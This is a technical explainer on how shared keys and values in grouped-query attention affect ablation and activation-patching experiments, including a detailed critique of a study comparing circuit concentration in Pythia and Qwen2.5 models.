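Some models also normalise queries and keys before taking their dot product. As *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) sets out, the model divides each query and each key by its own root mean square, $\rho$, and multiplies the coordinates by learned gains, which are usually the same for all heads in a layer. If $D_q$ and $D_k$ are diagonal matrices of these gains and rotation comes after normalisation, the score is

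$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^{h})^\top D_q\, R_{j-i}\, D_k\, W_K^{g}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\rho(W_Q^{h} x_i)\;\rho(W_K^{g} x_j)} .$$

The numerator still contains one matrix for each distance, but the denominator depends on the two tokens, so no fixed matrix gives the score. The query's $\rho$ is the same for every source token, so it only makes attention sharper or flatter. The key's $\rho$ differs between source tokens and can change their ranking. With the query (1, 0), the keys (6, 8) and (3, 0) have dot products of 6 and 3, so the first key scores higher. Dividing by the keys' root mean squares, about 7.07 and 2.12, gives 0.85 and 1.41, so the second key now scores higher.

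The first key scores lower because of its second coordinate, which adds nothing to its dot product with this query. Another head in the group may depend on that coordinate, since all heads in the group use the same key. Anything that enlarges a shared key for one head therefore lowers its score for the other heads, unless they also respond to the added part. This also complicates the induction circuit. When a previous-token head's output enters a later head's keys, it adds a term to the numerator and rescales everything else in those keys. Analysts can restore linearity by recording the values of $\rho$ on one run and holding them fixed on the next, as they do with attention weights, but they then miss the rescaling.

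Normalisation further restricts the allowed changes of basis, which must now preserve the relative sizes of all keys and of all queries. This rules out separate scale factors for different pairs of coordinates. Combined with rotary encoding, it leaves at most one rotation angle per pair, or 32 angles for a head of dimension 64. If the gains within a pair are unequal, even that rotation changes the scores. The overall sizes of $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^g$ no longer matter, because normalisation divides them out (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero). The remaining changes preserve angles, so the cosine similarity between two keys of the same group no longer depends on the choice of basis, as it does with rotary encoding alone. None of this applies to value vectors, because normalisation acts only on queries and keys.

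## Choosing between the query head and the key-value group as the thing to ablate

In gpt-oss-20b, eight query heads share each key and value, so changing a key or value while the model runs affects all eight, even if the experimenter meant to test only one.

### Four interventions and the heads they affect

At position $i$, head $h$ averages the values of its group $g$,

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, v_j^g ,$$

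and writes $W_O^h z_i^h$ to the residual stream. The attention weights $A_{ij}^h$ depend on the head's own query $q_i^h$ and on the shared keys $k_j^g$. An experimenter can intervene on any of these four vectors:

| Vector changed | Heads that change in the same layer | Positions where their output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Head's output $z_i^h$ | head $h$ only | $i$ |
| Head's query $q_i^h$ | head $h$ only | $i$ |
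| Shared key $k_j^g$ | all heads in the group | $j$ and every later position that can see $j$ |
| Shared value $v_j^g$ | all heads in the group | $j$ and every later position that can see $j$ |

A change to a key or value therefore affects more heads and more positions than a change to a query. Key weights likewise affect every head in their group. *QK-Wanda* (2026), a method for deleting unimportant weights, scores each query weight by its effect on one head, but scores each key weight by the sum of its effects on all heads in the group, of which there are four in Llama-3.1-8B.

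Most circuit studies intervene on $z$. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) explains that this avoids the complication of shared keys and values, because every query head has a separate vector at this point. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) sets a head's $z$ to zero, which removes that head's whole contribution and leaves the other heads in the layer unchanged. It does this at every position because a head can also affect the answer by writing to an earlier position that a later layer reads.

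An experimenter can remove outputs and values by setting them to zero, but not queries or keys. A head with a query of zero gives every visible token the same score, so it spreads its attention evenly and still produces an output. Zeroing one token's key gives that token a score of zero, which may be higher than before. If ten other tokens each have a score of −5, the token with the zeroed key receives about 94% of the attention. To stop a head from attending to a token, the experimenter has to set that token's score to a very large negative number before the softmax.

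### How the choice changes a count of important heads

Suppose four heads in one group each add 1 to the correct answer's logit, and no other component affects it. Removing one head's output lowers that logit by 1. Setting the shared value vector to zero at every position lowers it by 4, because all four heads then output nothing.

Researchers often summarise a circuit by the number of ablations needed to cause a certain amount of damage, such as 80%. Here 80% is 3.2 logits. Removing three outputs costs only three logits, so the count is four by output ablation, but it is one by value ablation. The model is the same in both cases. The gap between the two counts depends on how the important heads are distributed:

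| Where the four logits come from | Output ablations for 80% damage | Value ablations for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Four heads in one group | 4 | 1 |
| Two heads in each of two groups | 4 | 2 |
| Four heads in four different groups | 4 | 4 |
| One head that adds all four logits | 1 | 1 |

In a model where each head has its own keys and values, every head is its own group, so the two methods always agree. Comparing such a model with a grouped one by value ablation could make the grouped model's circuit look a quarter of the size, even if its heads did the same work. Any comparison between the two designs, such as the one between Pythia and Qwen2.5 models in the next section, therefore has to specify the unit of ablation.

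Dividing by the number of available units helps only in some cases. In a layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, four query heads in one group are 12.5% of the query heads, and the key-value head they share is 12.5% of the key-value heads. If each of the four belongs to a different group, they are still 12.5% of the query heads but use 50% of the key-value heads.

The size of a group also differs between models. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), which studies models that compress their stored keys and values, replaces the outputs of all heads that read one key-value head. With 16 query heads and 4 key-value heads, one knockout replaces four vectors of 128 numbers each. With 16 query heads and a single key-value head, it replaces all 16 vectors, the layer's entire attention output at that position, so a large effect is much less surprising.

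Zeroing the shared value everywhere has exactly the same effect as zeroing the outputs of all heads in the group everywhere, but replacing them with averages does not. Averaging the shared value removes the differences between heads that come from attending to different tokens, while averaging each head's output separately preserves that head's usual contribution. In the earlier example with one-dimensional heads, two tokens had values of 2 and 10, and the two heads computed weighted averages of 4 and 8. Replacing both values with their mean, 6, makes both heads output 6, whatever they attend to. Replacing each head's output with its own average changes nothing if those averages are 4 and 8.

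The four-head example also assumes that the effects add up. Suppose instead that a later component adds four logits if it receives a signal from at least one of the four heads. Removing any single head then has no effect, but removing all four eliminates those four logits. The group's effect is the same as before, while the single-head effects now sum to zero instead of four. An experimenter can therefore tell redundancy from simple addition by comparing the group's effect with the sum of the single-head effects, but not from the group's effect alone.

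### Keys and values in the TransformerLens code

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026), a listing of the library's source code, shows where these choices arise in practice. Users can read or change activations at named points called hooks. The shared weights are `_W_K` and `_W_V`, while `W_K` and `W_V` are the copies repeated for each query head.

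Each request for `W_V` creates a new copy, so zeroing one head's entry in place changes only that temporary copy and the model runs as before. The experiment then shows no damage, which could be mistaken for evidence that the head is unimportant. The same edit to `W_Q` or `W_O` would work, because the library stores those matrices separately for each head.

The setting `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` determines what the key and value hooks contain. With Mistral-7B's layout of 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, the hooks hold the following number of vectors at each position:

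| Hook | Contents | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hook_q` | queries | 32 | 32 |
| `hook_k` | keys | 8 | 32 |
| `hook_v` | values | 8 | 32 |
| `hook_z` | head outputs before $W_O$ | 32 | 32 |

With the setting off, the code computes eight keys and eight values, passes them through the hooks, and only then repeats each one four times, so changing one at the hook affects all four heads in its group. With the setting on, the code uses the expanded weights from the start and skips the later repetition, so changing one entry affects only one head. Without an intervention, both settings give the same predictions because the four copies are equal.

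With the setting off, entry 3 of `hook_v` belongs to key-value head 3, which serves query heads 12 to 15, while entry 3 of `hook_z` belongs to query head 3, which uses key-value head 0. A script that uses the same index for both will run without an error but patch the values of four unrelated heads.

Normalisation can also make a patch to one head's query affect other heads. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), the code for recent OLMo models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, joins the queries of all heads in a layer into one vector and normalises them together. Replacing one head's query at `hook_q` therefore rescales the queries of every other head in the layer. Patching at `hook_rot_q`, after normalisation and rotation, keeps the change within one head.

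Path patching, which sends a change to one chosen later component, is limited by the same sharing. TransformerLens has an option that gives each head a separate editable input, but *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows that it is unavailable for grouped-query models, probably because four heads with different inputs would need four different keys and the group has only one. The error message directs users to an alternative with separate inputs for queries, keys and values. Its key and value inputs have one entry per key-value head, so patching an earlier head's output into a later head's keys affects the whole group.

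### Changing one head's copy of a key or value

Ungrouping lets an experimenter create a state that never occurs in the trained model. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the value of token b changes from 10 to 2. If the shared value changes, both heads compute an average of 2, and the group writes (0, 2, 2). If only head 1's copy changes, the group writes (0, 2, 8). No text can give token b a value of 2 in head 1 and 10 in the other head, because the model computes one value for each token and both heads use it.

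The result can still be informative. Changing head $h$'s copy of the value at position $j$ changes its output to

$$z_i^h + A_{ij}^h\,\big(v_j^{\text{new}} - v_j^g\big),$$

so it amounts to an output patch limited to what the head took from one token. It measures how much of that value's influence passes through head $h$. It doesn't predict what would happen if the value itself were different, since the other heads would then change too. The resulting output may also be quite ordinary. Head 1 would write 2 in the unmodified model if it attended only to token a.

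Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used this kind of intervention for keys in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. It has 32 query heads per layer, and four heads share each set of keys and values. They showed the model a row of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" For each test, they paired two runs with different images and questions, and copied activations from the source run into the target run. To patch a key, they recomputed one head's attention scores at one token using the source image's keys, and left the other three heads in the group unchanged.

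Patching only the source's queries into eight heads made the model answer the source's question about the target's image in 81.0% of cases. Patching only the source's image keys into eight heads made it read the panel where the correct shape appeared in the source's image in 83.1% of cases. Patching both made it read the panel that held the answer in the source run in 95.0% of cases. Patching random heads from the same layers changed the answer in at most 0.1% of cases.

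If consecutive heads form the groups, the eight heads in the key patch belong to five groups. Replacing the shared keys would have changed all 20 heads in those groups, and at every later token too, so it could not have shown that these eight heads at this one token were enough. However, the per-head patch changes a head's scores for 576 image tokens, while the head's query has only 128 numbers, so in general no query could produce the same scores from the original keys.

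### The propositional reasoning circuit in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2

*A Implies B* (2024), a study by researchers at Purdue University and Google, shows how these choices affect a full circuit analysis. It examines how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B solve small logic problems. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the model should write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". The study focuses on the first token of this proof because the model must find the right rule and the right fact before it can write "A".

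To find the heads involved, the researchers changed the variable in the question. If the question asks about E instead of C, the proof has to begin with D instead of A. They ran the model on the original problem, replaced one activation with its value from the altered problem, and measured how far the model's preference moved from A towards D. A score of 0 means the preference didn't move, and a score of 1 means it moved as much as it does when the question itself changes.

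They then tested whether the heads they had found were sufficient. They fixed the outputs of all other heads at their values from the altered problem and let only the circuit run normally. The 13 heads of the Gemma-2-9B circuit restored 94% of the normal preference for the right answer. In Mistral-7B, a similar circuit restored 98%. The researchers sorted the heads into four families, and the circuit failed when they left out any one of them. This table gives an example of each from Gemma-2-9B, written as (layer, head). The last column shows the remaining preference as a share of normal, and it is −1 when no heads run normally:

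| Family | Example | Where the example attends | Activation that mattered | Preference without the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating heads find the rule that the question is about | (19,11) | over 85% on that rule's conclusion | query | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving heads carry this information to the last position | (23,6) | about 50% on the variable in the question | value | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing heads find the relevant fact | (26,12) | about 60% on the correct fact | query | 0.17 |
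| Decision heads find the variable to write | (30,9) | about 80% on the correct variable | query | −1.11 |

The evidence for the circuit as a whole comes from outputs, so it applies to individual query heads, and sharing doesn't weaken it.

In Mistral-7B, patching the outputs of single heads missed part of the circuit. *A Implies B* suggests that when one head is patched, the other three in its group may do a similar job and keep the answer unchanged. The researchers therefore also patched the outputs of all four heads in a group together, and found a strong effect for heads 24 to 27 in layer 9. Heads 25 and 26 had shown small positive effects on their own, and their attention patterns matched those of the rule-locating family, so the researchers added them to the circuit.

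A high score for a group doesn't establish masking, though masking is a plausible explanation. Four small effects can add up to a large one, as in the four-logit example, so the test is whether the group's effect exceeds the sum of the heads' individual effects. Masking can also occur without shared keys, since GPT-2 has backup heads and each of its heads has its own keys. Patching four heads from different groups would show whether heads that share keys cover for each other more than other heads do. Group patching also selects the group as a whole, so the evidence for choosing heads 25 and 26 is weaker than the evidence for their group.

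### What the key and value patches can attribute to one head

Changing the variable in the question cannot reveal much about keys. The rules and facts come before the question, and the model processes text from left to right, so their keys and values are identical in both versions. To test the keys, the researchers left the question alone, either swapped the order of the two rules or exchanged the truth values of A and B, and then replaced the keys in the affected part of the prompt.

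These patches acted on shared keys, and *A Implies B* reports them by key-value head. In Mistral-7B, exchanging the truth values produced a high score, about 0.34, for only one key, number 3 in layer 16, which heads 12 to 15 share. Heads 12 and 14 belong to the fact-processing family, so the result supports that label for the group. It cannot show how much each of the two contributes, or whether 13 and 15 contribute. The rule-order experiment found a group that the question swap had missed, heads 20 to 23 in layer 15. These heads also attended to the queried rule, though less accurately than the main ones.

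In Gemma-2-9B, two heads share each key, and the researchers credited one of the two:

| What changed | Shared key with a strong effect | Heads that use it | Head credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the rules | (17,4) | 8 and 9 | (17,9) |
| Order of the rules | (19,5) | 10 and 11 | (19,11) |
| Order of the rules | (22,2) | 4 and 5 | (22,5) |
| Order of the rules | (23,6) | 12 and 13 | (23,12) |
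| Truth values | (23,6) | 12 and 13 | (23,13) |
| Truth values | (25,3) | 6 and 7 | (25,6) |
| Truth values | (26,6) | 12 and 13 | (26,12) |
| Truth values | (28,4) | 8 and 9 | (28,8) |

Key (23,6) appears twice, credited to head 12 in one experiment and to head 13 in the other. Both could be right, since head 12 might read this key at the rules and head 13 at the facts. The attention patterns give some support for this, but the patches don't, because each one changed both heads. The entry for (25,3) is harder to accept because it lists head 6, while the circuit's fact-processing heads include head 7, which uses the same key and also had a strong effect when its output was patched.

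Value patches raise the same problem for the rule-moving heads. Head (23,6), which is unrelated to the key with the same number, shares its values with head (23,7). If the value patch replaced the shared vector, it changed both heads. A better argument for head 6 is that patching its output had an effect while patching its query or its key had almost none, so the change must have reached its output mainly through the values. A strong result from patching a shared key or value shows only that at least one head in the group matters, while a weak result counts against every head in the group unless their effects cancel out.

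Gandikota and colleagues' method could settle the disputed cases. For key (23,6), an experimenter could replace the key for head 12 alone and then for head 13 alone, testing each once with the rules swapped and once with the truth values swapped. If both attributions are correct, head 12 should account for most of the effect of swapping the rules, and head 13 for most of the effect of swapping the truth values.

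## Whether shared keys and values concentrate circuits in fewer heads

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that models with grouped-query attention concentrate a circuit in one or two heads, while models with separate keys and values spread it over tens or hundreds. If so, circuits in many large current models would be easier to find than those in older and smaller ones. Venkatesh also reports that circuits in grouped-query models stay in the same heads for easy and hard questions, which would make them easier to monitor for safety.

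### The comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5

The study compares three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. It covers three tasks:

- **Indirect object identification** is the John-and-Mary task. Damage is the fall in the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong name, measured on 500 sentences.
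- **Induction** uses 200 sequences of random tokens in which the first token of an earlier pair appears again at the end, and the model has to supply the second.
- **Factual recall** draws on 493 facts such as "The capital of France is Paris". Venkatesh measured accuracy once on the facts that each model knew (its own facts) and once on those that all three models in a family knew (shared facts).

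Venkatesh ranked the heads, removed them one after another and counted how many ablations it took to cause 80% damage:

| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Indirect object | Induction | Own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 16 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
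| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 counts are lower in every column. To conclude from this that sharing concentrates circuits, one has to accept four premises:

- One ablation removes the same kind of unit in both families.
- The number of ablations reflects how many heads do the work.
- The damage comes from losing the mechanism for the task, not from breaking the model in general.
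- The families differ because of sharing, not because of their training.

### What one ablation removed in Qwen2.5

Each key-value head in these Qwen2.5 models serves six or seven query heads. As in the four-head example, the comparison with Pythia is therefore fair only if Venkatesh removed single query heads in both families.

The paper is inconsistent about which heads were ablated. Venkatesh describes ablating a key-value head, which disrupts all the query heads that use it, and calls this "value zeroing". But the paper lists head 7 in layer 4 as the most important head for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only two key-value heads per layer, so the number must refer to a query head. For the two larger models, the text attributes accuracy losses of 97.2% and 92.8% to ablating one key-value head in layer 0, but the caption of the table with the same figures attributes them to ablating every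 head in that layer.

The ranking for the John-and-Mary task suggests what happened. These are the top five heads in each Qwen2.5 model:

| Model | Layer | Top five heads, in order | Query heads in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 to 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 to 6 |

The top five heads in each Qwen model all belong to one group and appear in numerical order. Five heads drawn at random from one layer would share a group only 1.5% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B and less than 0.1% in the 7B model. The pattern makes sense if the code zeroed the whole group's value whichever query head it was testing. All heads in the group would then get the same score, and a sorting routine would leave them in their original order. The 7B list starts at 1 instead of 0, so the tie there may not have been exact. Pythia's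 top five heads are scattered over several layers.

If this reading is right, the Qwen2.5 counts understate how many query heads each experiment silenced:

| Task and approximate model size | Pythia, query heads removed | Qwen2.5, ablations reported | Qwen2.5, query heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, 1.5B | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Indirect object, 7B | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Induction, 1.5B | 22 | 6 | 12 to 36 |
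| Induction, 7B | 28 | 6 | 14 to 42 |
| Shared facts, 1.5B | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| Shared facts, 7B | 93 | 1 | 7 |
| Own facts, 7B | 4 | 1 | 7 |

The induction rows are ranges because several of the six ablations may have targeted heads in the same group, and zeroing a shared value a second time has no effect. The last ablation must have affected a new group, since it raised the damage above 80%, so the experiment zeroed the values of at least two groups.

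These figures don't show that Qwen2.5 is less concentrated than Pythia. One of the six or seven heads in a group may have caused all the damage, but the indirect-object result could equally come from a circuit with more heads than Pythia's. The induction result is just as ambiguous. Only the gap in factual recall is too large to be explained by the change from ablating single heads to ablating groups, and even there, just four ablations were enough for Pythia-6.9B on its own facts.

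An engineer can disable several heads of a grouped-query model at once because they share keys and values, regardless of how they divided the work during training. In this practical sense, the claim that sharing concentrates circuits in fewer heads is true by design.

### What the number of ablations measures

If ten heads pass a result along a chain, removing any one of them breaks the task, so the count is one. If each of the ten can do the whole job alone, all ten must be removed, so the count is ten. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first mapped the John-and-Mary circuit, found 26 heads in GPT-2 small, some of them backup heads. Pythia's counts of two to five therefore depend on how many heads are indispensable and how many have substitutes, so they don't measure the size of its circuits.

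The count also depends on the order in which heads are removed. Venkatesh scored heads for the John-and-Mary task on only 20 sentences. The top head in Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.772, but removing it in a separate check lowered the logit difference by 0.535, from 0.389 to −0.146. A noisy ranking has little effect on the count when one ablation is enough. When many heads have small effects, noise places unimportant heads early in the list and raises the count. This would tend to widen the gap between the families.

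For induction, Venkatesh scored heads by how strongly they attend to the right position, without measuring their output. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that produced them, found that a score based on attention alone worked worse than one that included the head's output. Some of the 22 and 28 heads removed from the larger Pythia models may therefore have contributed little.

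The induction count for Pythia-160M is uninformative because the model did worse than random guessing before any ablation, leaving no performance for ablation to reduce. Venkatesh concludes that the model has no measurable induction circuit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used the same model to study induction heads, so the failure may be specific to this test.

### Contradictions in the factual-recall results

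Factual recall shows the widest gap, but several of its numbers conflict. Venkatesh reports that all three Qwen2.5 models need exactly one ablation, then says in the same paragraph that Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight. Eight is more plausible. Ablating all of layer 0 reduces that model's accuracy by 36.4%, to 0.345, so it must have started at about 0.54, which matches the 267 facts it knew out of 493. Ablating layers 0 and 4 together leaves 12.7%. If that figure is on the same scale, removing every head in both layers reduces accuracy by 77%, less than the 80% drop supposedly caused by removing a single head in layer 4.

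If the right number is eight, and each ablation disabled a different group of seven query heads, the experiment removed 56 in total, more than the 36 or 50 removed from Pythia-1.4B.

Venkatesh reports two results for Pythia-6.9B that can't both be true of the same ablation and accuracy measure. Ablating layer 16 causes 100% damage on the model's own 357 facts, but ablating any single layer causes no more than 30% damage on the 84 shared facts. The shared facts are a subset of the 357, so if the model gets all 357 wrong, it also gets those 84 wrong.

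Pythia-160M supposedly needs 135 of its 144 heads ablated, probably because the removal order left some essential heads until late. It is hard to believe that a model could still reliably connect "France" with "capital" after losing most of its attention heads.

Another table gives the effect of the most important head in each of the two larger Pythia models. In Pythia-1.4B, on its own facts, that head scores 0.903, and the average logit gap is 1.006. Venkatesh defines the score as a drop in either logits or accuracy but does not specify which applies here. If the score is a drop in logits, one head accounts for 90% of the gap, and Pythia's factual recall looks almost as concentrated as Qwen2.5's. If it is a drop in accuracy, ablating one head is enough to pass the 80% threshold, which contradicts the reported figure of 36.

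The claim about stability also relies on comparing own and shared facts. In Qwen2.5 the most important heads were the same for both sets, and in the two larger Pythia models they changed. However, the two sets overlap much more in Qwen2.5:

| Model | Own facts | Shared facts | Shared as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 84 | 92% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 84 | 32% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 84 | 24% |
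| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 230 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 230 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 230 | 70% |

Two nearly identical sets of questions should give nearly identical results. Pythia-160M, whose two sets overlap by 92%, also has the same count on both. A fair test of stability would use sets that overlap equally in both model families.

### Whether damage to layer 0 reveals a circuit

In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most damaging ablation for the John-and-Mary task involves the same layer-0 key-value head as the most damaging ablation for factual recall. This is head 1 in the 1.5B model and head 0 in the 7B model. Working out who received a drink and recalling the capital of France require different information, so separate circuits for them should differ at least in part. One would expect this overlap if these heads do something that almost every task needs.

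The other 27 layers build on the output of layer 0. Zeroing one key-value head there removes the output of half of the layer's query heads in the 1.5B model and a quarter in the 7B model. The later layers then receive an input unlike any they received in training, and they may fail at many tasks for that reason alone.

As a control, Venkatesh removed a randomly chosen head from a middle layer, which caused no damage and sometimes improved the result. So zeroing values is not harmful everywhere, but this control can't show that the damage from layer 0 is specific to the task. Testing that would require applying the same ablation to ordinary text and unrelated tasks. If the model's predictions get much worse there too, the ablation has broken something the model needs for more than this task.

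*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes the stricter standard of comparing a circuit's score with those of many reference circuits. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 56 key-value heads, so an experimenter could test each of them on a dozen tasks. A head in the John-and-Mary circuit should rank high on that task and lower on most others.

After the ablation, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models preferred the wrong name, with logit differences of −0.146 and −1.030. This suggests that the damage was not completely general, since a model reduced to noise would have no preference. But the wrong name occurs twice in the sentence and the right one only once, so a damaged model that merely favours repeated words would also choose it.

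The models were also not very good at the task to begin with. Their logit differences ranged from 0.29 to 1.37, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which used different sentences. With a difference of 0.389, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the right name only about 1.5 times the probability of the wrong one, compared with 35 times for GPT-2 small. A fairly small disturbance could erase Qwen2.5-0.5B's preference for the right name.

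### Sharing and training

Venkatesh acknowledges that the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of architecture from those of training. He considers shared keys and values the simplest explanation, but says that only matched models, trained with and without sharing, could isolate its effect. The factual recall prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions.

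Comparing the Qwen2.5 models with each other doesn't help show whether sharing concentrates circuits, because they all have six or seven query heads per group. Between the 0.5B and 1.5B models, the most damaging head moves from layer 23 to layer 0 for the John-and-Mary task and from layer 4 to layer 0 for facts, which Venkatesh calls a phase transition. Since the degree of sharing barely changes, something else must have caused the move and might also explain part of the difference from Pythia.

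### Evidence from individual query heads

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for concentration. They wanted to replace most of the attention in Qwen3-1.7B, a grouped-query model, with a more efficient mechanism, and needed to know which heads to keep. They tested the model on finding a number or code hidden in a long, unrelated text. They replaced the output of one query head at a time with its output from a run with a different hidden answer, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They kept the original outputs of later attention layers so that other heads could not compensate. They then traced which earlier heads fed the important ones.

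Of the 448 query heads, 29 (6.5%) changed the preference by at least 1%, while 407 changed it by less than 0.5%. Tan and colleagues then removed heads in order of importance and measured the accuracy of the model's answers. Removing about 1% of the heads, four or five in total, cut accuracy from nearly perfect to a small fraction. When they removed heads at random instead, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for the first several removals.

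This experiment uses the right unit and a much better control, and it shows that a grouped-query model can depend on very few query heads. The important heads are scattered over several layers, mostly deep in the model, and ten layers contain both important and replaceable heads, so the result doesn't support a single bottleneck. The experiment also didn't compare this model with one that has separate keys and values, so it can't show that sharing them caused the result.

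The figure of 29 is probably too low, partly because of backup heads, as Tan and colleagues note. When they retrained the model with full attention in 10% of the heads instead of 25%, accuracy on texts with several hidden items fell from 38% to 19%. Their choice of comparison prompt may also hide some heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, swapping one answer for another, as Tan and colleagues did, would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, whereas one of them ranks second with a prompt designed to disrupt the detection of repeated names.

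In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model. They put the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how strongly each of the 1,536 query heads in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B attended from the second copy to the first. Few heads scored high, and almost all of those were in the second half of the model. A version of the model trained for reasoning had much the same distribution.

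Zhou and colleagues also tested indirectly whether the model needs the high-scoring heads. They let the 210 highest-scoring heads, about 14%, keep access to the whole text. The rest could see only the last 8,192 tokens and the first four. After brief retraining, the model performed about as well as before on long texts. When only about 10% of the heads kept full access, its score on a set of mathematics questions was 79.3% instead of 88.2%. The model's dependence on distant text is therefore fairly concentrated, although retraining may have let the remaining heads take over some of the work.

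### Retrieval heads with and without sharing

Sharing can be credited with this concentration only if models without sharing show less of it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) counted the heads that copied at least 10% of the requested tokens from a long text. They made up about 3% to 6% of all heads in every model tested, including Llama 2 7B, which has separate keys and values for each head, and Mixtral 8×7B, which shares them between heads.

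Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, made a finer count. At each step of the answer, they recorded a head as retrieving if it attended most strongly to a token in the hidden passage and the model then produced that token. One of their five models, Llama-2-13B, has separate keys and values:

| Model | Keys and values | Heads retrieving at an average step | Heads that ever retrieved | Evenness of use |
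|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | separate | 0.4% | 11% | 134 heads |
| Llama-3.1-8B | shared | 1.3% | 23% | 45 heads |
| Llama-3.2-3B | shared | 1.4% | 22% | 20 heads |
| Qwen3-8B | shared | 1.8% | 36% | 61 heads |
| Phi-4-mini | shared | 0.8% | 23% | 35 heads |

The last column converts the entropy that Lin and colleagues report into the number of equally active heads that would give the same value. Llama-2-13B, the only model here without shared keys and values, uses the smallest fraction of its heads, both at a single step and over the whole test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if sharing concentrated circuits in fewer heads. But Llama-2-13B also spreads the work most evenly among the heads it uses, which fits the claim. The answer therefore depends on how we define concentration, and one model without sharing is too few to decide it.

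The same experiment gives little evidence that sharing makes circuits more stable. On a scale where 1 means that the same heads retrieve at two consecutive steps, Llama-2-13B scored 0.50 and the grouped-query models scored between 0.28 and 0.51.

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) offers some support from a related design, multi-head latent attention, in which a layer computes the keys and values of all its heads from one compressed vector. The paper detected five induction heads among the model's 192 heads, all in the same layer. It suggests that the compressed vector made it more efficient for these heads to work together in one layer. This remains a hypothesis, because the paper compared the model with earlier findings on other models instead of with a matched model. The result also doesn't show how many induction heads the model needs, only where they are.

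### Matched models and a deciding experiment

Researchers have already trained models that differ mainly in how they share keys and values. *codemindv2* is a public collection of 19 models, each with about 63 million parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens. Each model differs from a common baseline in one feature. Some have separate keys and values for each head, some share them within groups of heads, and some have one key-value head for the whole layer. *Nine attention variants, one Pareto plot* provides another public set of models, with six layers of eight heads. Both projects compared the models' performance and efficiency, but not their circuits.

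Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a comparison at a more useful scale. In 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, grouped-query attention performed as well as separate keys and values for each head. Because the models performed equally well, a difference in their circuits would not simply reflect a difference in ability. But the developers did not examine the circuits either.

An experiment to settle the question could train models with 16 query heads per layer and 16, 4 or 1 key-value heads on the same data in the same order. Each design would need several random initialisations, because two models of the same design can also develop different circuits. Sharing keys and values removes parameters, so some runs should restore the total elsewhere, for instance in the feed-forward layers. The comparison should use the same prompts for all models and include only those that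 every model answers correctly.

For each task, the experimenter would patch the outputs of single query heads with their outputs on a comparison prompt, then repeat this with a second kind of comparison prompt. The experimenter would count how many heads must be patched to remove 80% of the performance, and how many are enough to preserve 80% when all the others are patched. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses a test like the one behind the second count, corrupting everything outside a proposed circuit. The second count avoids the problem with chains, because a chain of ten heads needs all ten to work and so counts as ten. The experimenter would also zero shared values as a separate measurement, and run every intervention on ordinary text to detect general damage.

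The possible results have different explanations:

| Change as sharing increases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer value ablations, but the same number of query heads, in no particular groups | The unit of ablation is larger |
| Fewer query heads on both counts | Sharing concentrates the circuit |
| The same number of query heads, but more often in the same group | Sharing gathers the heads together without reducing their number |

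The rate in the last row should be compared with chance. In a layer with four groups of four heads, two heads chosen at random belong to the same group 20% of the time, so only a clearly higher rate would count as gathering.

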